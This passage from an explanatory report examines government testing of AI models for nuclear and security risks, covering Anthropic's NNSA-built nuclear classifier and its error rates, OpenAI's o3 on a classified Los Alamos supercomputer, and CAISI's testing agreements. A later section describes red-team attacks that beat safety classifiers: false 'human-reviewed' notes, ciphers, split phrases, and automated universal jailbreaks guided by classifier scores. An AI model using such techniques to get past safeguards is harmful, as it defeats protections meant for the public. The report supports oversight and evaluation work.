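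Both calculations assume that the prompts were independent, which they probably were not. Anthropic generated them from a limited set of NNSA examples, so many may have been similar, and a classifier that gets one prompt right will tend to get similar ones right. It is also unclear whether the final figures came from prompts that had not been used to develop the classifier. Axios reported that Anthropic used synthetic prompts both to train and to test the classifier. Anthropic describes them only as test material, but it revised the classifier after each round of feedback. If it then tested the revised version on the same prompts, the results would overstate its performance.

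The 96 percent figure, which led most of the coverage, is the least informative of the three because it depends on the mix of prompts. A program that labeled every prompt as concerning would have scored 73 percent. If half the prompts had been benign, the same classifier would have scored 97.4 percent.

### From the test to real conversations

Hardly any real users are trying to build a nuclear weapon, so harmful conversations make up a much smaller share of real traffic than of the test. With so many more benign conversations than harmful ones, even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones.

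The rate of misuse is unknown. Suppose that users have 100,000 nuclear conversations with Claude and that one in 1,000 is concerning. The classifier would catch about 95 of the 100 concerning ones. The table shows how many false alarms it would also raise, and what share of all alarms would be false. The last column shows the result if misuse is ten times rarer. All the rates are assumptions except the detection rate, which comes from Anthropic's test, and the 3.7 percent, which is the upper limit derived above.

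| False-alarm rate | False alarms per 100,000 nuclear conversations | Share of alarms that are false, if 1 in 1,000 is concerning | The same, if 1 in 10,000 is concerning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | about 3,700 | 97.5% | 99.7% |
| 1% | about 1,000 | 91.3% | 99.1% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 51.3% | 91.3% |
| 0.01% | about 10 | 9.5% | 51.3% |

Anthropic's results are compatible with every row of the table, so its test is not enough to support its suggestion that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. The table covers only conversations about nuclear subjects. The false-alarm rate across all of Claude's traffic should be much lower, because the classifier presumably rarely flags requests for recipes or spreadsheet help.

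By the same rule of thumb, Anthropic would need to test about 3,000 benign prompts without a false alarm to show that the rate is below 0.1 percent. It could easily generate that many, but NNSA's specialists would have to check the labels. Anthropic's own staff could review real conversations instead, but they lack the specialists' knowledge, and the specialists are not allowed to read those conversations. Synthetic prompts only partly make up for this.

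A classifier can be useful even when most of its flags are false alarms. Reviewing a thousand flagged conversations to find 95 that matter is far easier than reading 100,000. But a flag would be a poor reason to cut someone off automatically, since that person would more likely be a nuclear engineering student than someone dangerous.

### What deployment showed

When Anthropic announced the classifier, the company was already running it on an undisclosed percentage of Claude's traffic as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. Anthropic wrote that real conversations were "more complex and surprising" than the synthetic ones, but judged that the classifier still performed well.

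The classifier raised some false alarms after events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, flagging conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic did not name the events, but they probably included the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Such news is hard for a classifier because people with no previous interest in the subject start asking how much enriched uranium a country needs for a bomb. Synthetic prompts written before the events would have done little to prepare the classifier for these questions.

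Anthropic corrected these errors with hierarchical summarization, which reviews several flagged conversations together. One question about enrichment can look suspicious on its own, but next to dozens of others that mention the same air strike, it looks like curiosity. The added context showed that the conversations were harmless. If a second step of this kind removed 95 percent of the false alarms and kept all the correct ones, the 1,000 false alarms in the table's second row would shrink to about 50, and only about a third of the remaining alarms would be false. Anthropic has not published the real figures. Judging conversations as a group also carries a risk, because someone with bad intentions who asks the same questions during the same week might be mistaken for another newspaper reader.

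Anthropic's evidence that the classifier catches dangerous conversations in practice comes from its own red teamers, who were testing Claude with deliberately concerning prompts and did not know that the classifier was running. The classifier flagged their prompts. This was a better test than the synthetic prompts in one respect, because the red teamers were not writing with the classifier in mind. But Anthropic did not say how many prompts they sent or whether any got through, so the episode doesn't provide a detection rate. The company also did not describe any case in which the classifier caught an outsider who was actually seeking a weapon.

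It is also unclear what Anthropic does when a conversation still looks suspicious after review, and whether it would tell NNSA. The synthetic prompts kept users' conversations away from the government during development, but this does not show what happens to a conversation the classifier flags now.

Anthropic can run the classifier without NNSA but would have trouble keeping it up to date. If specialists found that a new model could help with a step that earlier models got wrong, someone would have to add that step to the indicators and check new prompts. The Energy Department's review of its dealings with Anthropic, which began in early 2026, may have interrupted that work.

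### What the list gives away

Each item on NNSA's list, like a precise test question, shows what the specialists consider important. A state with a weapons program might also notice what is missing. If the list covered one route to a weapon in detail and barely mentioned another, NNSA might be keeping the second secret or might think it unpromising.

The list may also give Anthropic a hint of the detailed test findings that NNSA otherwise withholds. NNSA drew on its red teaming to write the list, so some items could be there because Claude gave troubling answers on those subjects. The hint is weak, because an experienced weapon designer could have written much of the list without using Claude.

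NNSA can protect itself by writing broad indicators, choosing subjects already prominent in open literature, or adding irrelevant items. Each makes the classifier less precise, and irrelevant items also waste reviewers' time. An indicator that perfectly separated weapons work from reactor work might have to be so specific that it would itself be classified.

If the classifier works silently, it reveals less to the public than a filter that blocks answers, because outsiders have no refusals to learn from. Anthropic describes it as a tool for monitoring traffic, so the user may see no difference between a flagged conversation and an ordinary one. A suspended account would reveal some information, but only slowly and without showing which message was responsible.

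Sharing the method with more companies increases the risk that the indicators will leak. *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, a web page from the Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry's safety body, warns that publications in this area can create "information and attention hazards". An information hazard is the harm that true information can do when it spreads, and an attention hazard comes from pointing people to a danger they might have overlooked. The forum says it will publish work on nuclear topics only after experts have reviewed it.

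### Whether other developers adopted it

Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as a blueprint for any developer willing to work with NNSA. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. More than a year later, there is no public evidence that any of them has done so. The forum and its members may have exchanged the method privately, but they have not announced doing so.

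During 2025, the Frontier Model Forum held workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), a research and training organization, and it released a summary on January 30, 2026. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) reports that experts pointed out at the start that progress is difficult without extensive nuclear expertise and access to highly classified information. The forum avoided this problem by studying the security of civilian nuclear sites instead of weapons design.

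There the experts worried most about theft of material that could be used in a weapon, and about sabotage that releases a large amount of radiation. The forum cites an international definition in which the most sensitive category of material starts at 2 kilograms of plutonium, or 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to at least 20 percent. An AI model might help a thief or saboteur by piecing together a site's layout from scattered public documents, planning an attack, or writing messages that deceive the staff. The forum considers these possibilities theoretical and says they need further research.

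A classifier built from NNSA's indicators would be of limited use against such people, because someone can ask about delivery schedules and security cameras at a power plant without mentioning weapons physics. A single agency would also struggle to write the corresponding list for civilian sites, since the sensitive details differ between plants and countries.

The Frontier Model Forum mentions classifiers, with a link to Anthropic's article, only as one safeguard that developers could apply. Other options include removing certain information from models and putting less of it online. The Forum reports "substantial uncertainty" about what more is necessary and which industry should do it. It also argues that nuclear material is harder to obtain than knowledge, so protecting nuclear sites may do more good than restricting models. That argument also weakens the case for Anthropic's classifier,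 although a classifier might detect a would-be bomb maker long before they get close to nuclear material.

The Vienna center (VCDNP) similarly concluded in its own report that the job of reducing these risks would fall disproportionately on the nuclear security community, and it recommended regular communication between that community and AI developers. This conclusion is convenient for the developers, whose forum funded the workshops, though VCDNP (2025) describes the paper as independent research. The organizations held a further meeting and a panel in Vienna on December 2 under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

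OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company manages severe risks, explains why it gives nuclear weapons less attention than other threats. OpenAI says it builds its weapons safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats, and it defines the two higher levels on its scale for weapons risk entirely by what a model could contribute to those threats. The framework notes that a bomb requires fissile material and specialized equipment as well as expertise, and that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development "outside of a classified context". The company promises to keep working on the problem with national security officials, some of whom already had its models on a classified network.

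## OpenAI's models on a classified Los Alamos supercomputer

On January 30, 2025, OpenAI announced an agreement to put one of its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for scientists at all three nuclear weapons laboratories to use. The model was to run on the government's own machine, whereas NNSA's copy of Claude ran on Amazon's servers. The scientists use it mainly for research, and there is no public sign that anyone has examined it on Venado for dangerous knowledge. The arrangement still matters for testing because OpenAI gave a government laboratory a copy of the model's weights, which it keeps secret. It also put the three things a classified test needs on one network: a commercial model, secret weapons data and weapon designers.

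### From the agreement to the launch

Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported that OpenAI and Microsoft were to install o1 or another of OpenAI's o-series models on Venado. These are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Venado, which contains 2,560 Nvidia chips suited to AI, had opened in 2024 and was used for unclassified science. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would move the machine to a classified network.

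The laboratory did not think it could match the companies by itself. Jason Pruet, its AI director at the time, said that industry was so far ahead, and investing so much, that working with it was "the only possible path" (Dickman (2025), *Q&A with Jason Pruet*). He also said that countries are building their own AI because they don't want anyone else to control it. Having a copy of the weights on a government machine partly addresses both concerns.

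In May 2025, OpenAI brought the weights of its o3 model to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security, according to Joshua Keating, who visited the laboratory in January 2026 for Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. His is the only detailed account of the delivery. OpenAI had released o3 to the public the month before but keeps its size secret. A model with a trillion weights, stored in two bytes each, would fill two terabytes and fit on a single portable drive, making it easy to carry to a laboratory but also easy to steal.

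On August 28, 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on Venado and that the machine had moved to the classified network "earlier this year". Vox dates the move to August. Pruet said in March that researchers from the University of California, the University of Michigan and other universities could use Venado. If the machine moved only in August, o3's weights may have spent the summer on a computer that outsiders also used.

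Los Alamos planned to use the machine, among other things, to study how plutonium ages and to make sure that safeguards against biological threats work. NNSA's acting administrator, Teresa Robbins, said the agency was already using AI to analyze diagnostic data, design experiments and run its facilities. Scientists at the three laboratories type questions to o3 from their desktop computers, much as the public does with ChatGPT. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that he was surprised how fast people came to depend on it.

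Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory has named a successor to o3 on Venado. In 2026 OpenAI wrote only that it had deployed "advanced reasoning models" there. Because Venado has no internet connection, a newer model presumably requires another delivery, and the weapons scientists may be using a much older model than the public has. Moving Venado also cut off some unclassified projects, one reason Los Alamos planned two more AI supercomputers for summer 2026, one for weapons research and one for less sensitive science. OpenAI has since signed a broader memorandum with the Energy Department to share information and negotiate further agreements.

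### The terms

The agreement is not public. The fullest statement of its terms is a sentence in OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025). That sentence covers the laboratories' work on reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials, which OpenAI promised to support with "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice on AI safety from its researchers who have security clearances.

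It is unclear from that sentence who carries out the review, whether OpenAI can refuse a use, and whether the review covers weapons design. Mike Lang, who now directs the laboratory's AI office, told Vox that AI tools could help find a high explosive that is less likely to go off when dropped, and weapon parts that are cheaper to make. Both uses would improve weapons, which goes beyond the purposes OpenAI emphasized.

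The cleared researchers are OpenAI's only known means of learning how the laboratories use o3. OpenAI can check ordinary customers' conversations for misuse, but the Venado logs are on a classified network. A cleared employee who saw a troubling use there could raise it with the laboratory but not with uncleared colleagues. If OpenAI has a veto, it therefore depends on what the government shows a few cleared employees.

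OpenAI also can't switch the model off remotely, which Anthropic apparently did when parts of NSA lost Mythos 5. A commercial or political dispute could not easily deprive the laboratory of the model, but OpenAI gave up the means of control it has over other customers.

As with Claude in the Top Secret cloud, protecting the weights depends on the people who run the machine. Encryption would protect the weights on a stolen drive, but an administrator could still get them while the model is running unless the chips kept the decrypted weights hidden. OpenAI and Los Alamos have not disclosed whether they use such protection, who holds any encryption keys, or whether OpenAI can require the laboratory to delete its copy.

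OpenAI took a limited risk in delivering o3 to the laboratory. The US government owns the laboratory, which has long experience of guarding secrets and does not compete with OpenAI. The company had already put o3 on sale, so the delivery did not reveal what the model could do.

Research use is also easier to arrange under secrecy than a test, because nobody has to report findings to the developer. For example, a plutonium specialist who gets a useful answer from o3 doesn't have to tell OpenAI. The Venado deployment shows that a developer will hand over its weights under some conditions, but not how a laboratory could report a classified finding to the developer.

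### The risk of theft

Jacob Wentz, a research intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, argues in the institute's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* that bringing AI companies and weapons laboratories together gives hackers a richer target. The classified weapons systems are on isolated networks, which he notes are not immune to attack. But much of the work around them, such as preparing data and training models, often happens in less restricted places, where a thief looking for a company's AI secrets might also obtain information related to nuclear weapons.

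Wentz also worries that if foreign hackers broke into a laboratory's computers only to copy a commercial model, American officials might mistake the theft for spying on the nuclear arsenal and retaliate more strongly than they would after an ordinary corporate break-in. He adds that the risk of stronger retaliation could deter some hackers. Others would target a partner with weaker security, as the Chinese group Silk Typhoon has done using stolen access keys and cloud accounts.

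He recommends renewing the law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks, designating leading AI companies as critical infrastructure, and checking the identity of everyone who joins a planned cloud service for scientific data. The most sensitive data would stay inside the laboratories.

OpenAI and Los Alamos do not appear to have answered Wentz publicly. They could reply that Venado's copy of o3 adds little to the danger of theft by hackers, because OpenAI keeps the same weights on servers that it uses to serve customers over the internet. Wentz mentions that OpenAI has reported break-ins aimed at details of its model designs. The reply is weaker against theft by insiders, since every additional copy has its own administrators. It also would not apply to a version trained further on secret data, which would contain something OpenAI's copy lacks.

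### When the weights themselves become secret

The weapons laboratories have good reason to want models trained on their classified data. Siva Rajamanickam of Sandia said in Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025) that "commercial large language models often fall short" on questions relevant to NNSA's mission because their makers lack access to the specialized data. Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing in NNSA's simulation program, said the agency would need a lasting ability to train and retrain models on its classified datasets. The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992. Los Alamos National Laboratory's August fact sheet, *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* (2026), proposes building "frontier-class AI models" with the laboratory's weapons-test data. Neither OpenAI nor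 the laboratories have said that anyone has trained o3 on that data.

Secret data can reach a model in several ways, and they have different consequences for the weights.

| Use of the secret data | Effect on the weights | Where the secrets may remain |
|---|---|---|
| A scientist types or pastes it into a prompt | None | Memory and logs |
| A search program finds documents and adds them to the prompt | None | Memory, logs and the search index |
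| Engineers train the model further on it | They change | The weights, as well as the training files |

After a model is trained further, nobody can identify which of its weights encode a secret. Testers can ask the model thousands of questions to see whether it repeats its training data, but even if it does not, a cleverer prompt might still extract a secret.

The law makes it hard to give such a file back. According to the eCFR, documents and other material containing Restricted Data are never declassified automatically, and only people authorized by the Energy Department can declassify them. This rule would probably cover the file if officials concluded that training had put Restricted Data into the weights, although that is an inference from the rule's general text. To release the file, an official would have to certify that its billions of numbers reveal no secret, and no known test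 can establish that. In practice, the retrained model would have to stay on the classified network.

OpenAI would be especially well placed to extract the secrets because it has the original weights. It could subtract them from the retrained weights to see what training on the secret data had changed. It would still have to work out what those changes meant, but it could also compare the two models' answers and look for subjects on which they differ.

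Engineers can partly separate the two sides' secrets with a technique called low-rank adaptation. They leave each large table of original weights, *W*, unchanged and train two much smaller tables, *A* and *B*, whose product is added to it:

*W′* = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it contains 100 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, together they contain only 320,000. The developer's secret is then in *W* and the government's is in *A* and *B*, so the laboratory could delete *W* at the end of a contract and keep *A* and *B*. But these are of little use without the model the laboratory trained them for, so it would still depend on the developer.

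Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore have already faced the risk that a model's weights might reveal sensitive data. They spent about a year building a prototype called Chandler using federated learning, which trains one model on data stored in several places. Each laboratory trains a copy on its own data, which stays where it is stored. Software then averages the three sets of weights and sends the result back to the laboratories for the next round.

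Although all three laboratories work for NNSA, they needed a memorandum of understanding before they could exchange the weights. Sandia Lab News does not give the data's classification level, but it reports that research will continue on ways to keep the model from memorizing or reproducing the data.

Nobody has settled who would own a model trained on several laboratories' secrets. Lee, an executive at a government contractor, writes in *Before You Can Ask the Question, You Have to Own the Data* that computer specialists from the laboratories discussed this at a 2026 conference. They thought the owner could be the laboratory that supplied the data, the operator of the computers, or the government office that paid for the work. If the model were built from o3, OpenAI would also have a claim to it, though most of the company's employees could never see it.

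The panel also discussed a design that avoids the problem by keeping the archives separate from the model's weights. A search system checks what a user may see and passes only that material to the model. But much of the laboratories' old data has inconsistent secrecy labels or none, so people would first have to review it and decide how each item should be classified.

The Pentagon faces the same choice. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* reported plans for secure sites where companies would train military versions of their models, and warned that intelligence such as surveillance reports could become embedded in the models. Later that month the government's Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO, 2026) told agencies not to enter classified information into AI systems on networks without the necessary approval. Its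 notice does not address whether model weights trained on classified information are themselves classified.

### What Los Alamos tested with OpenAI

Los Alamos had studied OpenAI's models before it received any weights, and the best-documented project concerned biology. In July 2024 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) announced an experiment to measure how much GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model, helps people with practical laboratory work. Earlier tests by the same research team had found that GPT-4 gave "a mild uplift" in providing information that could lead to a biological threat. But people in those tests completed written tasks and exchanged only text with the model, and someone who can describe a procedure may still be unable to carry it out in a laboratory.

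GPT-4o could also take in images and speech, so a user could show it a failed experiment and ask what had gone wrong. The researchers planned to have experts carry out and troubleshoot a harmless procedure of standard laboratory tasks. They would measure how much the model improved the share of tasks people completed and the accuracy of their work. The harmless tasks stood in for dangerous ones that call for similar skills.

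The laboratory was worried about models lowering the barrier for non-experts, but its announcement describes a test of experts. This is a weakness of the plan because results from one group are a poor guide to the other. Experts may gain little from advice that would help a beginner a lot, and they may be able to use advice that a beginner couldn't follow.

By January 2025 OpenAI was calling the collaboration successful, but it did not give the number of participants or the size of any effect. In 2026 OpenAI said that it and Los Alamos had "developed evaluations" of how scientists can use such systems safely in realistic laboratory conditions, but again gave no results. Restricted Data rules cannot explain the lack of results, because the experiment used harmless biological tasks. OpenAI and Los Alamos may have judged that detailed results would help people who intend harm, or they may not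 have finished the study as planned.

Even less is public about their work on o1. Los Alamos National Laboratory says it took part in projects that "assessed reasoning capabilities" of the model, but does not describe the questions or say whether they related to weapons.

### Testing nuclear knowledge without secrets

OpenAI has also tested its models' nuclear knowledge itself, using only unclassified questions. Its system card for deep research, a tool released in February 2025 that searches the web and writes reports, describes two multiple-choice exams. The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific wrote the first, which has 222 questions on subjects such as radioactive materials and nuclear weapons. The second has 87 harder questions that require expert knowledge, calculations or work experience.

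OpenAI acknowledges in the card that it had no access to classified information or Restricted Data. It says this limits its ability to assess how much the model could help someone develop a nuclear weapon, and that it needs to work closely with the Energy Department.

The exams are precise enough to detect a large improvement from one model to the next. If a model answers 70 percent of 222 questions correctly, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way. But OpenAI can include only questions whose answers it is allowed to know. A perfect score would therefore show that a model has mastered the open literature, as a good nuclear engineer has, but not whether it can get past the steps that remain secret, where its help would be most dangerous. The exams are also easier than real weapons work because they give the model four possible answers to choose from.

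To find out how informative the unclassified exams are, government specialists could give several models both OpenAI's questions and their own secret ones, and check whether the models that do better on one set also do better on the other. They would need to tell OpenAI only how closely the two sets of scores agree. If the scores agreed closely, OpenAI could use its own exams as an early warning and ask for a classified test when the scores rose. Los Alamos already has o3 on the right network for a first comparison, but neither side has said that anyone has tried it.

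## The interagency taskforce and CAISI's agreements with developers

NNSA and Los Alamos each made its own arrangements with a single company. But the government also wants to know whether models can help with hacking, disease and military technology, and its specialists in those subjects work for other agencies. Since November 2024 the Commerce Department's AI testing body, CAISI, has brought many of these agencies together in a taskforce, while negotiating with developers for access to their models.

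CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards for industry. It cannot order a company to hand over a model, so everything it gets from developers depends on voluntary agreements.

### From standards office to go-between

In August 2024 CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* recounts. By then NNSA had been testing Claude for about four months. On November 20 the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which it chairs.

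According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members from outside the Commerce Department were the Defense Department's AI office and the NSA, Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, the National Institutes of Health, and ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories. The members were to develop tests together, lend each other staff and equipment, and hold joint red-teaming exercises. Their work was to include nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological threats, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

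NIST did not name the ten laboratories, though the three that work on nuclear weapons were probably among them. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a research center in Washington State, announced its own membership. It sent Jessica Baweja, a psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, the head of its work on generative AI (PNNL, 2024). Baweja described the taskforce as a chance for specialists to evaluate models before their release. NNSA could not do this with Claude 3 Sonnet.

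The TRAINS taskforce started two weeks after Donald Trump won the 2024 election. Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* reported that the institute's future was in doubt because Trump intended to repeal the executive order behind it. He did so in January 2025, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as CAISI that June. By May 2026, TRAINS had participants from more than ten agencies, which NIST has not named. In June 2026, Trump also rescinded the 2024 memorandum that NIST had cited as the basis for the taskforce. It is unclear whether TRAINS has changed since.

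By November 2026 the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but nearly all the documents about its testing use the older name.

### How the agencies divide the work

NIST assigns its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to lead "unclassified evaluations" of commercial systems, with a focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. CAISI also coordinates tests with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. NIST's examples of risks do not include nuclear weapons, which were also absent from the institute's own testing under President Biden's memorandum.

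NIST has not published a procedure for tests that use classified information, but its announcements suggest the main steps. CAISI obtains the model from the developer, and its staff run the unclassified tests. Cleared specialists from a member agency either join the testing or question the model themselves on a classified network. The specialists report to the taskforce, and CAISI tells the developer whatever the agency allows it to share.

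A developer that works through CAISI can deal with one office instead of half a dozen. It may also find it easier to tell customers that it gave an unprotected model to a standards body than to a spy agency. But findings have to pass through one more office. If an engineer at the company doesn't understand a warning, the specialist who wrote it may have no direct contact with the company and be unable to explain it.

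### What the agreements allow

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its older agreements, and a spokesperson told Axios (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026) that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing. Anthropic therefore still had a testing agreement with the Commerce Department two months after the Pentagon formally declared it a supply-chain risk.

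NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the fullest official description of the terms. The government can evaluate models before and after their public release, and staff from other agencies may take part. Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, since refusals can hide what a model is able to answer. When the announcement was published, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that had not yet been released.

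The total works out to about two evaluations a month over the roughly 20 months since the first agreements. It does not show how thorough the evaluations were, since one might take an afternoon or several weeks. NIST has not said how many involved classified questions, how many concerned nuclear weapons, or whether any led a developer to delay a release.

NIST also wrote that the agreements "support testing in classified environments". This means that the developers have accepted such tests in principle, but not necessarily that any have taken place under the agreements. The phrase also does not specify who would hold the model weights. A developer could place a copy in a Top Secret cloud, as Anthropic did for NNSA, or send one to a government computer, as OpenAI did at Los Alamos.

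The contracts are not public. In May, *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that the administration had not disclosed their details or said what it would do if a model tested badly. That month, the Commerce Department removed a section about the three new agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the company's agreement mainly as joint research on better testing methods, alongside national security evaluations.

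### What a developer hands over

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes in unusual detail what the company gave government testers during about a year of work with CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. Both tested several versions of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers before the company released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The classifiers monitor conversations with Claude and are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards.

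Anthropic supplied models at every level of protection, from none to the full set of safeguards. Testers could first identify which harmful questions the unprotected model was able to answer, then try to get the same answers past one layer of safeguards after another.

The testers also received the design of the safeguards, a record of known weaknesses, and the detailed rules on which requests Claude should refuse. They could see the classifiers' scores as they worked, whereas an ordinary attacker learns only whether a message got through. If a classifier blocks everything that scores above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, three wordings that score 0.98, 0.95 and 0.62 will all be refused. An ordinary attacker can't tell which came closest, but a tester who sees the scores will work on the third. In the terms used earlier for exam results, a refusal or an answer carries at most one bit, while a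 score given to two decimal places can carry up to 6.7.

Giving government experts the scores and design documents makes the test severe but somewhat artificial. An attack that took them weeks to find with this information may be too difficult for the people Anthropic is worried about. Anthropic responds that without the information, testers would waste much of their time searching blindly. An outsider could also learn some of it by patiently probing the filter.

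Anthropic took a considerable risk, because the documents together amount to a manual for defeating Claude's safeguards and a thief could have stolen them from either government. In its account, however, Anthropic refers to "access" to models and does not indicate that either institute received the weights. If Anthropic kept the unprotected models on its own servers, it could have cut off access at any time.

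### What comes back

In return, Anthropic received working attacks. The testers could get a message past an early classifier by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed it. They disguised harmful requests with ciphers and substituted characters, and split dangerous phrases into pieces that looked harmless on their own. They also built a system that improved attacks automatically, and used it to turn a weak jailbreak into a universal one, which works for many harmful questions.

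Anthropic patched the weakness involving false notes, but another finding, a universal jailbreak, led it to restructure its safeguards, because blocking that single prompt would have left similar ones working. At critical times, its engineers were in contact with the testers every day. NNSA could tell the company far less about its tests of AI models for nuclear risks.

| | Safeguard tests by CAISI and the UK institute | NNSA's nuclear tests |
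|---|---|---|
| The developer supplied | Unprotected and protected models, safeguard designs, live scores | A copy of the model for a Top Secret cloud |
| The developer received | Working attacks and their causes | High-level metrics and guidance, later a shareable list of risk indicators |
| Secrets most at risk | The developer's | The government's |

Much of the difference comes from what was being tested. A report that Claude's classifier accepts false notes as true contains no weapons information. It reveals one of Anthropic's secrets, but the report goes to Anthropic. The testers could also choose their harmful questions from the company's list of prohibited requests, so they could give it a complete attack without disclosing anything classified. NNSA's specialists could not give a company a correct answer about a warhead without disclosing classified information.

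CAISI could therefore speak openly about how well a safeguard works even when another agency can't disclose what it protects. But a developer that knows how to block attacks may still not know which answers to nuclear questions most need blocking.

Anthropic's article does not separate CAISI's findings from the British institute's, and it gives no figures for how often the attacks worked. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI has said its work with NIST led to insights about two new vulnerabilities. However, Transformer noted in July 2026 that the documents published with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer, or the companies may have agreed not to publish what it told them.

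### The order to stop publishing

CAISI used to publish some of its results, most prominently on Chinese models. On June 9, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews. The pause was to last while officials carried out Executive Order 14409, signed a week earlier, under which NSA helps run a secret benchmark of models' hacking ability. CAISI would still test models internally and work with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the *Journal* article.

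The *Journal* connected the instruction to growing concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. No official has publicly explained how the reports would increase the risk of such misuse. They could show attackers which model is best at a given task. They might also undermine the secret benchmark, because anyone who knew a model's public scores and whether the government had placed it under special controls could start to estimate the threshold.

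People inside the government also objected. According to the *Journal*'s sources, some officials thought the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Senator Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on June 26 (Budd, 2026). He supported NSA's role but argued that published results help other researchers improve their tests, and that CAISI, through its reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek, had warned American businesses about unsafe models. He asked the administration to allow publication "to the extent possible", which would let some findings stay secret.

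The halt was only partial. On July 17, CAISI published NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), about a Chinese open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. CAISI judged the model's general abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. Such a report discloses little that an American developer would want to hide, and testers don't need an agreement with a company to examine public weights.

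Six days later, NIST published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report with the British institute on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In one test, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two best completed it six and seven times out of ten.

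These comparisons mean that readers of a report on a Chinese model can also learn about American ones. The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, the filters around a model, to reduce refusals, so the published averages reflect abilities that ordinary customers may be unable to use and that a developer might prefer to keep private.

CAISI's reports on Chinese models had also become narrower. In an August 13 letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked why the center no longer published its findings on propaganda and censorship in those models. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by ABC News, still described the center as having stopped publishing its research. The center does continue to issue guidance, and in early December NIST was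 inviting comments on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people perform tasks. But the newest model assessment on NIST's news list was the July report on Kimi K3.

The pause extends secrecy to results that may contain no classified information. Except for CAISI's reports on Chinese models, outsiders now depend mainly on what developers choose to publish about its tests. Developers have little reason to publicize bad results, and outsiders cannot check their accounts against the taskforce's findings because those are classified.

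### A weak position in government

CAISI's influence has not kept pace with its access. The White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days in April 2026, partly because of the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, his former employer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST has since been acting director. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this will let politics or the technology industry influence CAISI's findings, while others hope it will bring the center more attention and money.

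Transformer estimated CAISI's funding for 2026 at about $15 million, including part of a temporary loan. The British institute had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. CAISI apparently tested Anthropic's new model only days before the company switched it off in June, but its findings seem to have played little part in the government's order to restrict access. Even if a developer gives CAISI an unprotected model and receives a careful assessment, other officials may use different grounds to decide what happens to the model.

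### Proposals in Congress

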